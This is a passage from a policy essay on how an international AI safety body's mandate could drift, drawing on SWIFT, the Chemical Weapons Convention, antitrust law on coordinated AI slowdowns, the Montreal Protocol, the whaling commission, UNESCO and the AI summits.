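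After SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland at the end of 2009 and stopped storing its European messages in the United States, Washington needed Europe's consent to obtain them for the programme. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement by 378 votes to 196, and in July it approved a treaty with tighter terms. American officials may search the records only to combat terrorism and its financing, and must already have reason to connect the subject of a search with terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each request for data is as narrow as possible, and the Treasury must delete within five years any records it has not extracted.

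The treaty let the new use continue under restrictions, but these have weak points. In 2011 data protection inspectors found that the written requests were too vague for Europol to assess and that Europol had relied partly on oral briefings. In October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that the US National Security Agency had obtained SWIFT data by other means, the Parliament voted to call for the treaty's suspension. The vote was not binding, and the Commission kept the treaty.

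SWIFT is a good guide to what could happen to the AI body's records, but a poor guide to how the body would behave, because SWIFT had no power to inspect anyone. A few Treasury officials began the new use of SWIFT's records on their own. Bringing that use under a treaty took nine years, a change in where the records were stored, and a parliament with a veto. The country hosting an AI body's chip register could make similar demands unless the body's treaty protected the register from that country's courts and officials.

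### Legal and technical safeguards

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good legal model. Its inspectors enter commercial chemical plants, so governments added an annex on confidential information. Staff of the organization that carries out the convention may ask only for the minimum information they need, and they must classify what they receive and share it only with colleagues who need it. They sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and a special commission settles disputes about breaches. The convention also allows governments to use confidential data from the organization only in connection with their rights and duties under the convention. A similar clause in an AI treaty would rule out a merger case built on inspection reports, though officials would probably still remember what they had read.

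The protection is incomplete. The organization is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality, so a company that lost a trade secret might struggle to get compensation. The US Senate approved the convention in 1997 on the condition that samples taken in the United States not go to foreign laboratories. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack into the organization's wireless network from a car parked nearby.

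Some researchers want methods that reveal only whether a developer has kept to a limit, because a body can't leak or share data it never collected. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can already do a simple version of this by setting their analytical instrument to show only chemicals relevant to the convention, which keeps a factory's other compounds hidden.

Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen AI chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would not answer in time, so the auditor would learn whether each chip is in use but nothing about the calculation. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, could do something similar for safety tests. The developer and the evaluator would agree on a program, the developer would supply the model and the evaluator the questions, and each would see only the final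 result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also discusses power meters that detect tampering and report how much energy chips use over time.

If the body recorded only whether each limit was met, an official could not calculate the shares in the merger example. But yes-or-no records suit compute limits better than safety tests, because evaluators usually have to read the model's answers to judge what a test result means. The staff who revise the computing threshold would also need to know how large recent training runs were and how quickly algorithms were improving. Test results and training details would therefore be harder to protect than chip counts.

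These methods were not ready for use between rival governments in 2026. The board's brief, which reflects the position in June 2025, reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for hardware in production at scale, to "total impossibility". It expresses doubt that confidential computing would be secure against every state, and calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software for secret "backdoors", the risk the UNSCOM case illustrates. In the version of their proposal presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues still expect inspectors to need continued physical access to the chips at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms to reduce the number of inspections.

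A body founded soon would therefore start with the most intrusive methods, and its early files might be the most detailed it would ever hold. Those files would need a purpose limitation and a deletion date from the first inspection, because a rule adopted later could not recall copies that governments had already received.

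## Whether limits on AI development are already economic regulation

A purpose limitation would keep the body's files from competition authorities, but the body's own safety rules could change the market just as much. Some critics therefore argue that a body limited to catastrophic risks would regulate the economy from its first day, without any drift. A cap on computing power, a licence to train or a speed limit on AI progress determines who may produce, how much and when, as economic regulation does. The critics are right if economic regulation includes any rule on output or market entry, whatever its purpose.

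Events in the United States in mid-2026 showed how quickly a safety concern can lead to restrictions on sales. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that the model had similar capabilities. For a time, officials determined which companies could sell their best products, although they did not set prices.

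### What each tool does to the market

A cap on the compute in one training run limits how capable a new model can be, but not how many customers its developer may serve. The richest companies lose some of their advantage because they can't buy a better model with a bigger run, while companies with better algorithms gain. Chip makers lose sales. A cap can also protect existing models. A developer that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations before governments imposed a limit of 10²⁴ could keep selling a product that no newcomer could lawfully match, unless the body restricted old models too. If the body granted exceptions, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty, the first company to obtain one would have the market it covered to itself until a second company obtained one.

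Amodei made the best-known case for limiting the pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it now helped to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei described some of the coordination in the second step as "legally challenging" and said it would need government support.

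Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlined five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from building its successors entirely on its own. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also wanted Washington to keep its export controls while it sought an understanding with China, so his safety plan includes a trade restriction.

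The economic effect of a limit on the speed of AI development depends on how the body writes it. Suppose the leading developer's model scores 100 on some scale of ability and, without a limit, its score would triple every year, while a rival's model scores 50 and its score would quadruple. The rival would catch up in a little under two and a half years. If the body allows each company to at most double its own score every year, the rival never catches up. If it sets one ceiling for everybody, starting at 100 and doubling every year, the rival catches up after one year. The leader advances at the same speed under both rules, but it keeps its lead only under the first.

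Governments could also make access to their markets depend on compliance. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the body could in time enforce its standards by "conditioning access to markets on compliance". That incentive would be strong and would grow as more countries joined. It would also favour large companies, as Inserra says of regulation in general. A safety case costing $20 million would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. If the condition applied to whole countries, as in Trager's proposal, it would shut out harmless products along with dangerous ones.

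Some advocates would give the body a second task, sharing access to AI and the profits from it, mainly to attract countries that train no frontier models. This would be economic regulation on any definition. If developers had to set aside 5% of their computing capacity for 120 developing countries, India would receive less than 1% of the pool under an equal division and about a fifth under a division by population. Evidence about the dangers of AI would not help an official choose between these methods.

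The WHO has already taken on the task of sharing vaccines among countries. Under the pandemic agreement that its members adopted in May 2025, participating drug makers would give the organization access to about 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Members left the details to an annex that they had yet to negotiate. Poorer states wanted the arrangement because they had waited longest for Covid-19 vaccines, and they would have had much less reason to accept the rest of the agreement without it. Unlike a vaccine, a capable AI model can itself be dangerous to share. Sharing nuclear technology carried a similar risk, and India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

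### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei's legal difficulty is mainly with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

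Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models, until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

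The companies might not be able to use safety as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

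On 18 September, within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one, and the day after that its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof of intent, but they will have to show that the companies agreed to withhold products, not just that they talked about safety.

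According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, and many instead wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, including letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan before companies carry it out. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not name them, so the survey is a weak guide to what the profession thinks. One expert objected even to weighing safety against competition, because judges who accepted one reason unrelated to competition might go on to accept "myriad other such factors", which would be a kind of drift within antitrust law.

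A binding law would solve most of the companies' antitrust problem because, as Felstead notes, obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. But whoever ran the mandate would have to decide which companies could take part, what they could tell one another and whether the slowdown had lasted longer than the danger required. They would also have to check that the companies weren't using their meetings to fix prices or divide up customers. If an international body gave the order and courts could no longer hear antitrust complaints about it, that body would have to do much of a competition authority's work.

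Congress divided these responsibilities in 1975. American oil companies had to cooperate to carry out the International Energy Agency's emergency plans, so Congress gave them a defence against antitrust claims for doing so. In return, it required full records of their meetings and had federal antitrust officials monitor them. The agency planned for shortages without having to police competition. An AI body could likewise set limits and leave national authorities to supervise the companies, though each country would need its own law, since an American exemption does not protect companies in a European court.

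Informal approval would not be enough to protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to hold up prices by showing that federal officials had known about it. Companies that slowed AI development on an international body's recommendation, with no statute behind it, might be in the same position.

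### The case that leading firms would benefit

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion. Critics on the left are also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them, but evaluators who depended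 on AI companies for access might later apply to those companies for jobs.

Amodei gives the critics some support when he promises in his September essay that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A limit that froze each company's position would preserve the commercial advantage of the companies in front. But Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which exposes it to scrutiny that they can avoid. Motive is also a poor test of a proposed rule, since a self-interested company can propose a good rule.

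The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects to any AI regulator. He warned that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval while China raced ahead. A Fortune (2026) headline countered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Governments can separate safety rules from control of a market, even in an industry where the two developed together. In American aviation, the Civil Aeronautics Board once controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified aircraft as safe. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The FAA still regulates safety, and airlines now set their own prices.

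The critics also have a point, as drug regulation shows. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares AI safety rules to approval requirements so costly that they keep generic drugs off the market. Until 1984, American rules did something close to this by requiring most makers of generic copies of newer drugs to repeat expensive trials. Congress then let them rely on the original maker's evidence if they could show that their product was equivalent, and generics rose from about 19% of prescriptions to about 90%. An AI body could similarly let a small developer rely on tests of the model it had built upon. But the old drug rule had protected established companies for about two decades, and changing it took an act of the legislature.

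Both comparisons support testing and licensing better than they support a limit on the pace of AI development. An aviation regulator lets a manufacturer sell a better aircraft as soon as the manufacturer has shown it is safe, and doesn't limit how much better next year's aircraft may be.

### The Montreal Protocol

The closest precedent for an international limit on production is the Montreal Protocol, which is openly economic. The 1987 treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels, and then to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Members later agreed to a complete phase-out, which they moved up to 1996, and gave developing countries more time. They banned trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, except those that could show they were following its rules. In 1990 they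 created a fund, paid for by rich members, to cover poorer states' costs of switching to substitutes. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, which has approved more than $4 billion in spending.

Under the Montreal Protocol, national governments divided up the permitted output of CFCs. The United States gave allowances to existing producers and importers according to their business in 1986, which kept newcomers out and let the holders profit from scarcity. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover those profits. Yet every UN member eventually joined the treaty, so economic regulation need not deter states if they agree to it at the start. The ban on trade with non-members and the fund for developing countries gave reluctant governments two strong reasons to join. States would be harder to persuade to limit AI, because industry found good substitutes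 for CFCs and nobody has a substitute for a more capable model.

The Kigali Amendment did widen the Montreal Protocol, by adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases had spread largely because the treaty drove companies to replace CFCs. Officials could not add them on their own. Member states had to propose the amendment, and they spent seven years overcoming resistance from India, Gulf states and others, some of which won later deadlines. Members adopted it by consensus in October 2016, and each state then had to ratify it. The US Senate approved it only in 2022, by 69 votes to 27.

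The treaty has a quicker procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Members can adopt a decision that binds everyone without ratification, if necessary by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries, though in practice they have always reached consensus. A state that dislikes the result can only leave the treaty. An AI treaty could use the same division, with a quick vote to change a compute threshold and ratification by each state before the body took on a new kind of harm.

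The Montreal Protocol has powers over production and trade like those proposed for an AI body, but it relies on governments to report on themselves and has no inspectors who could widen its work on their own. Its members have never reversed the Kigali expansion or removed a group of chemicals from the treaty's list.

More than 160 states have consented to the amendment by ratifying it. From 2033, they must stop trading in HFCs with states that have not. A state that refuses to ratify will still be free to make the gases, but it will have few countries to sell them to. This is pressure rather than drift, because the treaty does not limit that state's own production. The same trade restriction would be much harsher in an AI treaty. If access to members' markets required accepting every later amendment, a country whose companies depended on software exports could hardly refuse one on jobs or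 disinformation.

### Separating side effects from regulation

A treaty could separate safety rules from economic regulation by what officials need to know to set and apply them. If officials need only facts about danger, such as test results, security and the size of a training run, any change in market shares is a side effect. If they need to know prices, profits or market shares, or have to decide which companies deserve to grow, they are regulating the market. A safety limit should also stop applying to a developer that proves its model safe, since a limit that still applies after such proof must be serving some other purpose. By this test, the American CFC allowances were economic regulation, because officials had to divide them according to each company's past business.

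A uniform cap on training runs passes the first part of this test because an inspector can apply it without knowing who owns the chips or what the model will earn. It passes the second part only if the body grants exceptions on evidence of safety and offers every applicant the same terms. The cap would become economic regulation if each company received an annual allowance of compute, because the body would then have to decide each company's share. The same would be true if governments kept the cap to protect jobs, which MIRI suggests some leaders may want.

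Limits on the speed of AI development are harder to classify. A rule that makes every developer wait until evaluators have confirmed that its model is safe closely resembles aircraft certification and counts as safety regulation. A limit on each company's rate of improvement is economic regulation, because it fixes the order of the competitors and continues to bind a company that has shown its model to be harmless. A ceiling that applies equally to all developers is a borderline case. Officials could base it entirely on how well safety research was keeping up, but in an industry with five leading developers, they would know which company each new ceiling held back.

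## Who holds the votes as membership grows

The founders of an AI body could agree on a narrow scope and then lose control of it as other states joined. The new members would have had no part in the original agreement, and many might want the body to protect jobs or share out access to AI. With enough votes, they could change the body's direction under its own rules, without a new treaty. As with the IAEA's amendment rule, this would still be drift for any founder that was outvoted.

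### How many newcomers it takes

Suppose the body has 30 founding states, of which 24 want it limited to catastrophic risks and 6 want a broad scope, and every state that joins later also wants a broad scope. To win a simple majority, the broad side needs 25 votes against the other side's 24. It starts with 6, so it needs 19 newcomers. A two-thirds rule requires twice as many votes as the narrow side has, or 48, which takes 42 newcomers. A three-quarters rule requires three times as many, or 72, which takes 66. If even one of the 24 has a veto, no number of newcomers is enough.

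Newcomers are unlikely to all want the same thing. If one in five sided with the founders who favor a narrow mandate, the side favoring a broad one would need many more newcomers.

| Voting rule | Newcomers needed if all want a broad scope | Newcomers needed if four in five do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 19 | 31 |
| Two thirds | 42 | 105 |
| Three quarters | 66 | 330 |
| Veto for one narrow-scope founder | Never | Never |

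In the second case, the broad side could still reach two thirds but never three quarters, because only 163 members of the United Nations would be left to join.

Founders can also change their minds, and under a three-quarters rule each one who switches to the broad side reduces the number of newcomers it needs by four. If elections brought new governments to power in four of the 24 founders and all four switched, that number would fall from 66 to 50. Abstentions have a similar effect if the rule counts only votes cast. If six of the 24 abstained, 48 newcomers would be enough.

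Most organizations use more than one voting rule, typically requiring a supermajority to amend the treaty but only a simple majority to adopt guidelines and sometimes the budget. If a simple majority decided both in an AI body, the broad side could control the guidelines and the budget once 19 newcomers had joined, but it could not amend the treaty until another 47 had. In the meantime it could tell evaluators to test models for persuasive falsehoods, or cut inspections to pay for a unit on unemployment. Founders who watched only the amendment clause would miss this. The IAEA partly guards against it by requiring a two-thirds vote of its members to approve the budget. In the example, that rule would raise the number of newcomers needed to control the budget from 19 to 42.

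A supermajority rule also makes a change hard to undo. If the broad side won by 72 votes to 24 and kept its 72 votes, the narrow side would need 216 votes to restore the old scope, which is more than there are states.

Founders could weight votes to avoid being outvoted as membership grows. At the IMF, votes depend largely on each member's financial contribution, and the United States holds more than 16% of them, enough to block any amendment that needs 85% of the vote. An AI body could weight votes by computing capacity, but states with little of it would then have less reason to join.

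### The International Whaling Commission

Whaling countries wrote most of the 1946 treaty that created the International Whaling Commission. They wanted to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The commission sets catch limits in a schedule attached to the treaty, which it can amend by three quarters of the votes cast, as the International Court of Justice (2014) explained in a judgment on Japanese whaling. An amendment does not bind a member that objects in time. The commission can also pass nonbinding resolutions by simple majority, according to Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission*.

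By the early 1970s, several founders had given up whaling and begun to favour conservation. In 1972 a UN conference voted 52 to 0 for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, according to *Whaling commission is marking its 70th anniversary* (2019), an article by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Similar proposals failed at each of the commission's next three meetings. The 1973 vote was 8 to 5 in favour, so supporters already had a simple majority nine years before they reached the three-quarters majority they needed.

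New members gave the International Whaling Commission enough votes to halt commercial whaling. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* describes an influx, from 1979, of countries that had never hunted whales but wanted to save them. One of them was landlocked Switzerland. By July 1982 the commission had 38 members, and Japan and the Soviet Union were warning that a ban would break it up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982). That month the members voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, with five abstentions.

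The 25 votes were 78% of those cast, and two more votes against would have defeated the proposal. If the treaty had required approval by three quarters of all 38 members, the proposal would have needed 29 votes and failed. Drafters of an AI treaty could make proposals considerably harder to pass by basing the threshold on all members instead of votes cast.

The moratorium changed how the commission used its powers more than what it regulated, since setting catch limits had been its job from the start. In 2014 the court held that the commission could vote to emphasize conservation or whaling but could not alter the treaty's purpose, which includes both. The commission's later move into new subjects is closer to drift. In 1991 it passed its first resolution on a small species, criticizing a Japanese hunt that was killing more than 40,000 Dall's porpoises a year, according to EIA's *Celebrating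 the global ban on commercial whaling* (2022). It has since taken up pollution and climate change as threats to whales, and some members still deny that it has any authority over small species. These subjects needed only a simple majority because they came in through resolutions and the agenda.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium. Norway's objection still stands, and EIA reported in 2022 that Norwegian whalers were killing more than 500 minke whales a year. Japan withdrew its objection in 1986. Australia later told the court that Japan had done so under pressure, particularly the prospect of American trade sanctions. An objection procedure therefore protects a state only to the extent that it can withstand pressure from its trading partners.

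An AI body would find it harder to offer members a right to object. Norway's hunt does little to undo the whaling moratorium, but a single large state that objected to a cap on training runs could make the cap pointless. A treaty could avoid this problem by letting members object to new subjects but not to the original limits.

### What the court decided about outvoted members

After withdrawing its objection, Japan used an exemption that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan's first Antarctic programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Australia challenged the second programme at the International Court of Justice in 2010. It argued, among other things, that the commission's resolutions had narrowed the exemption, so that researchers could kill whales only when they could not answer their questions any other way.

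The court rejected that argument because many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all members, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not count as an agreement among the parties about what the treaty meant. Hilary Charlesworth, the judge Australia had appointed for the case, took the same view of contested resolutions in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth*. This is the most reassuring part of the whaling case for an AI body. On this reasoning, a majority that passed a resolution declaring disinformation a "catastrophic risk" could not impose that reading on a member that had voted against it.

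Japan still lost the case, by 12 votes to 4, because the programme's design did not fit its stated aims. Resolutions played a part, in which members had asked governments, by consensus, to consider whether researchers could get the same results without killing whales. The judges held that members have a duty to give such recommendations due regard, and they found no evidence that Japan had studied the question, according to the court's summary, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). If a state lets a guideline through by consensus, perhaps out of politeness, a court may use it years later. Founders who want a narrow scope would be wise to ask for a recorded vote on any guideline that goes beyond catastrophes, and to vote no.

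The ruling bound only the countries in the case. Later that year, the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (2014) called the ruling a "highly authoritative guide" to the exemption. In 2015 Japan began a smaller Antarctic hunt and stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. A court protects outvoted members only if the others cannot opt out, so an AI treaty would need to make the court's jurisdiction compulsory.

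### Recruiting members on both sides

Japan's side also tried to win by adding members. Any country can join the commission by notifying the US government, so neither side could keep the other's recruits out. The main exception was Iceland, which wanted to rejoin while rejecting the moratorium. In 2002 members refused it full membership by 25 votes to 20, according to The Independent, but let it in a few months later. Opponents accused Japan of buying the votes of poor countries with aid, which Japan denied.

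By 2005 the International Whaling Commission had 66 members, and a proposal to lift the ban on commercial whaling failed by 29 votes to 23, according to CBS News' *Commercial Whaling Ban Upheld*. Before the next meeting, The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* counted 37 members likely to vote with Japan and 30 against. It predicted that the new majority could not lift the ban but could stop the commission's conservation work. The majority was smaller than that in June 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution declaring the ban "no longer necessary", according to Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. The same meeting narrowly refused to drop small species from the agenda. A year later, Japan's opponents had recruited enough countries of their own to reaffirm the ban.

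In 2018 Japan proposed letting members of the commission adopt measures by simple majority. Members voted the plan down, and Japan hinted that it might leave, according to Courthouse News. It left in 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and gave up its Antarctic hunts. Its departure did not change the commission's policy, and members again reaffirmed the moratorium at a meeting in Peru in September 2024, as The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* (2024) reports. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell just short of three quarters of the vote at the same meeting, according to OceanCare's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium*. Neither side can now make a binding change, so the 1982 moratorium remains in force.

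The commission is a fairly close precedent for an AI body's voting rules but a poor one for its staff. The commission's secretariat had only 18 people when Discover Wildlife described it, so nearly all the pressure for change came from governments and campaigners.

### UNESCO and the world's news

UNESCO is the best-known case of newly joined states steering a body towards content regulation. The comparison with a body limited to catastrophic risks is only partial, because UNESCO's mandate was never narrow. Its 1945 constitution included promoting "the free flow of ideas by word and image", so its remit covered the news media from the beginning. Its members disagreed about whether governments should have a say in what the media carried.

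UNESCO had 20 members when its constitution took effect in 1946 and about 150 by 1980, many of them former colonies. Each member has one vote in the General Conference. In the 1970s, many of the newer members complained that four Western agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the world's foreign news and covered poor countries mainly when something went wrong there. They asked for a "new world information and communication order", with more balanced news and help in building their own media.

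The Soviet Union supported the campaign for its own reasons. In 1976 members debated a draft declaration that would have made states responsible for the international activities of all media under their jurisdiction, which could have justified censorship. Western governments resisted, and in 1978 members adopted a milder text without that provision. In 1980 a commission led by Seán MacBride, an Irish statesman, published a long report on the subject. The General Conference then adopted principles for the new order, including that journalists' freedom was "inseparable from responsibility".

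None of this bound any government, and UNESCO never licensed or punished a journalist. But the principles were a formal standard, and Western news organizations feared they would lend respectability to governments that controlled the press.

The United States paid a quarter of UNESCO's budget and had one vote. In 1983 it cast the only vote against the next budget. It left at the end of 1984, complaining of politicization, hostility to a free press and free markets, and uncontrolled spending, so the information order was only part of the reason. Britain left a year later. The two had paid nearly 30% of UNESCO's income. In 1989, under a new director-general, members adopted a communication strategy that put the free flow of information first and dropped the language of a new order. This reversal came about 13 years after the 1976 draft and required the loss of two large contributors. Britain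 returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

A similar split appeared in 2012 at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Eighty-nine states signed revised telecommunications rules, but the United States, Britain and dozens of others refused, partly because they feared the rules would extend government control over the internet.

A large membership could raise the UNESCO complaint at an AI body almost unchanged. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the models that answer questions for people everywhere, and a government that thinks the answers misrepresent its country might ask for "balance" as a condition of passing a safety test. If a simple majority wrote the test guidelines, the request would need only 19 newcomers in the example above. But a US threat to withdraw would be much stronger than it was at UNESCO, because UNESCO could carry on with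 less money, while an AI body would lose most of the developers it was meant to supervise.

A member that leaves also gives up its vote while it is away. The United States quit UNESCO for the second time at the end of 2018 and rejoined in July 2023. In its absence, the remaining members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which the United States did not endorse on its return, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The United States has since given notice that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

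### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are the closest precedent involving AI. They have no treaty, votes or powers, so they can show how an agenda changes but not how binding rules do.

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, brought together 28 countries and the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, concentrates on frontier AI and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also includes bias, privacy and deceptive content among the issues to address, and lists disinformation beside cybersecurity and biotechnology as a special concern.

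The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, though leading developers also promised there to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 had separate tracks on subjects such as culture and the future of work. By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the subject had changed almost completely. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources, and does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund have endorsed it.

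All of it is voluntary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text. Frontier companies separately promised to share anonymized evidence of how people use AI, partly to inform policy on jobs, and to test models in more languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes these as safety commitments. Both are useful, but neither is mainly about preventing a catastrophe.

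Changes of host, rather than the voting mechanism, may explain why the summit agenda widened while the guest list more than tripled. France and India, which hosted the two summits that changed the agenda most, were both at Bletchley in 2023. So were Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2027 and 2028 according to Swissinfo (2026). The first participants had different priorities all along, and each host was free to promote its own. An AI body whose chair rotated among members and drew up the agenda could change in the same way without admitting any new members.

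The summits moved towards economic subjects and away from speech, and the New Delhi text never mentions disinformation. The United States, China, Russia, Iran and the European Union all had to accept that text. They could agree that everyone should have access to AI, but never on what people may say. If new members do widen an AI body's remit, they will probably find it easier to assemble a majority for sharing access and training workers than for regulating what models produce.

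Before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues considered three scopes for the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025). The narrowest covers only the safety of advanced AI. The next adds its benefits, such as scientific discovery and fairer access. The widest includes problems that do not depend on advanced models, such as manipulated content and misinformation, and could draw the summits into disputes like those over social media.

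They recommend splitting the summits into two tracks. A core group would handle the governance of advanced AI, and membership would depend on factors such as a country's AI capabilities or its jurisdiction over leading developers. A larger group of countries would discuss AI in the public interest, with an agenda set by the host. The core group would choose the hosts, and three successive hosts would plan together, which would limit how far any one host could move the agenda.

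The two tracks would let more countries take part without adding votes on safety. The Carnegie paper warns, however, that when governments spread the work over several institutions, dissatisfied states can more easily go elsewhere or set up rivals. Countries left out of the core group would have to accept rules they had no part in making. The more binding those rules became, the harder it would be to keep these countries in the second track.

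The organizers of the next summit have not adopted the split. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. That is close to the middle option, though content may return to the agenda. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries in a coalition that promotes freedom online, listed disinformation among the threats from AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

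Governments that wanted a narrower agenda have started to meet in smaller groups. Nine states signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, a tenth of the number that had endorsed the New Delhi text nine months earlier.

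## What a crisis does to a mandate

A crisis can change what an organization does within weeks, while new members and shifting votes usually take years. This is partly because governments that would normally object do not want to look obstructive during a crisis.

### Leaps and slow drift

Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls a sudden enlargement of powers in an emergency an authority leap. The organization takes new powers quickly and in public, and its leaders argue that the emergency leaves them no choice. The most powerful members approve, or at least do not object, while weaker states and sometimes individuals lose out because they have to obey. In mission creep, as it is usually described, officials extend their work little by little, and member governments fail to notice or stop them. Close supervision by members can guard against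 creep, but it works poorly against a leap because the most influential supervisors are willing to let it happen.

An organization's powers can grow horizontally or vertically. They grow horizontally when it takes over work that belongs to another institution, such as a legislature or a court, and vertically when it overrides the rights of those it governs, such as a state's right to refuse a treaty or a person's right to a hearing. Both can happen without drift, since an organization can gain a great deal of power over a subject it already covered.

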